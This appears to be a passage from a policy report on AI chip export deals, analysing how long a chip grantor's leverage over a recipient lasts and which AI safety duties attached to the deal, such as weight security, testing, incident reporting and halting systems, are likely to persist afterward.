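Chips provide leverage as long as the recipient can't get what it wants without them. How long that lasts depends on whether it wants to reach a certain level of AI capability or keep up with the leading companies.

Better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips a recipient needs to reach a fixed level of AI capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that once took 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips 116 days to train could be matched two years later with 1,000 of them in about 81 days, and a company could buy that many from smugglers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) relies partly on such progress when it argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. It cites DeepSeek, which produced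 a highly competitive model at low cost despite the controls, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

Efficiency gains also increase the danger from chips the grantor has already delivered. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 100,000 chips can do in the fifth year what 600,000 could have done in the fourth. The grantor therefore has the most reason to want the safety duties kept when its leverage is weakest.

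A recipient that only wants to use AI has an even easier alternative in open-weight models. The best of these are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed models, a lag that hardly matters to a hospital or a tax office. The recipient still needs chips to run them, but fewer, and older ones will often do. The supply of these models is not guaranteed, though. CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from its support for open-weight models.

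A company that wants to keep up with the leaders can't rely on efficiency alone, because its competitors' algorithms are improving too. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a company kept buying the same amount every year, its share of the new supply would fall by 94 percent in three years. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

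Such a company will therefore need large numbers of new chips until another supplier, most obviously China, can provide them. Leicht judged in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* in 2025 that Chinese exports of complete AI systems were still a few years away, mainly because China couldn't make enough chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 units of its leading AI chip in 2026. Even if Huawei managed this, Chinese companies could use all of them. Beijing's refusal of licensed Nvidia chips also gives Huawei customers at home, which slows its exports now but may help it become a serious exporter later.

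The table gives rough estimates for a recipient outside China.

| What the recipient wants | Its main alternative to licensed chips | How long the leverage probably lasts |
|---|---|---|
| To use good AI | An open-weight model on fewer or older chips | Already weak |
| To train a model as good as today's best | Better algorithms on a small number of chips | One to three years |
| To keep up with the leading developers | Chinese chips in large numbers | Until about 2030, with a wide margin of error |

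If the imagined deal began in early 2027, the fourth batch would ship in early 2030, when it may be worth less to the company than the first batch was. The grantor should therefore ask for the most valuable safety work early.

### What the recipient keeps needing

Leicht doubts that a country can buy independence by buying chips, because it will soon need newer ones and will still depend on other people's models. Chips also break, and their software needs updates. Leicht calls training frontier models on 100,000 H100s an absurd goal for an importing country, and that is roughly what the imagined company wants to do.

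These needs give the grantor some leverage after the last delivery, but it is limited. If each chip lasts five years, the company needs only repairs and software for the two years after the fourth delivery, then must replace its first batch at the start of the sixth year. If it expects licensed replacements to be worth $150 million more to it than the next-best chips, the prospect of losing them would be just enough to make compliance worthwhile under the earlier assumptions. It would not be enough if a Chinese supplier halved that advantage.

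Withholding software updates is a poor sanction for a safety breach. Many updates fix security flaws, so without them a company's model weights would be easier to steal. Refusing spare parts or replacement chips makes more sense.

Many governments already want to reduce this kind of dependence, and Chatham House advises American allies to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. A grantor that makes new demands with every repair will encourage them to look for another supplier.

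### What makes a practice outlast its incentive

Domestic law helps because it keeps applying after the foreign reward ends. Cambodia's rule that exporters must accept inspections did more to keep the monitors in the factories than any promise to Washington. The quota talks also led Cambodia to set up an arbitration council for labor disputes, which resolved 85 percent of the 28 cases it heard in its first ten months. But the EU's newer members show that a law can stay on the books without being enforced, so the grantor should also ask which office will enforce the law and who will pay for the enforcement.

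Trained staff know how to continue a practice, and sometimes their jobs depend on it, as in the offices that the EU's new members built before accession. If the imagined company has its own team for protecting model weights, someone will object when a manager proposes to cut that team. But skilled people leave for better-paid jobs, so the company has to keep training new ones.

Pressure from customers can replace pressure from the grantor. Nike stopped buying from Cambodia after a BBC program about apparently underage workers, and returned after the ILO published its first report. In the study by Ang and colleagues, factories whose main buyer had a public policy on social responsibility had compliance about 4 percentage points higher, though such buyers may also choose better factories to begin with.

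Customers mostly demand protection for themselves. A bank that stores its own model in the data center will pay for strong security. But if another company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm would fall mainly on strangers, so few customers would pay to have that model tested.

Public disclosure costs little and lets customers, journalists and regulators notice when a company drops a safety practice. It works only if somebody is watching and the company cares what they think. A state-backed company with guaranteed sales to its own government may not care about public criticism.

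Safety practices are also more likely to last if they cost little to maintain. In the Cambodian studies, factories were about 7 percentage points less likely to make an improvement if it needed physical equipment that would be costly to remove. But once they had made such a change, they were about 1.5 points less likely to reverse it by the next visit, a large difference given an average reversal rate of 3.5 percent. A grantor should therefore use its leverage on expensive one-time changes, which a company is reluctant to make but likely to keep.

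### Which AI safety duties would survive

The table applies these features to the five duties in the imagined deal and to the safety frameworks that many AI companies have already published. Costs are yearly.

| Duty | Cost | Law | Trained staff | Customers | Public disclosure | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights | $30 million | Possible, but rarely detailed | Very helpful | Strong demand from those who store models there | Limited to audit results | Mostly, except the theft drills |
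| Report training runs | $6 million | Easy to write | Slightly helpful | No demand | Yearly totals | Only if the law requires it |
| Admit outside testers | $12 million | Possible | Little help, since outsiders have the skills | Demand from a few large buyers | Useful if testers can publish | Probably not |
| Report incidents | $4 million | Exists in California and the EU | Slightly helpful | Demand for news that affects them | Useful but embarrassing | Only if the law requires it |
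| Halt a model | $8 million | Possible | Very helpful | Weak demand, since drills interrupt service | Results of drills | The system would, the drills might not |
| Follow a published framework | Very little | Exists in California | Slightly helpful | Some demand | Easy | The document would, its contents might not |

Securing model weights is the most expensive duty but the most likely to last, because the company and its customers both lose if someone steals a model. Much of the money also goes into walls, locks and access systems, which nobody gains much by removing. The theft drills are more likely to be dropped, because they are inconvenient, they sometimes embarrass managers, and a company can cancel them without anyone outside noticing.

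Outside testing is unlikely to last because it costs money and delays every new model by at least 30 days. The company would be tempted to shorten the wait as soon as the last chips arrived. If it stopped outside testing and no longer kept records of training runs, it would save $18 million a year in direct costs while keeping the safety measures that customers can see.

Some of these duties could last if the company sells its models in a market whose laws require them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. They must also notify the European Commission when a model meets the act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same number as in the imagined contract. If the company offered its own models in Europe, these duties would continue whatever the chip grantor did, but they wouldn't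 cover a model that the company kept for its own government.

The grantor should therefore ask the host country to make training reports and incident reports a legal requirement before the first batch ships. A government that won't pass a short law to get 100,000 chips is unlikely to pass it after they arrive. Next, the company should finish the physical security and the halting system before the second or third batch, while it could still lose chips for a delay.

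Testing and training records are the least likely to survive without help, so the two sides could set aside money for them during the deal. A fund of $36 million would pay for both during the two years between the last delivery and the first replacements. An independent trustee should hold the money, so that neither a new government in the grantor's country nor the company, in its next budget, could cancel the work. The agreement would still have to give the testers a right of access for those years, because the company could otherwise refuse to let them in even if their fees were already paid.
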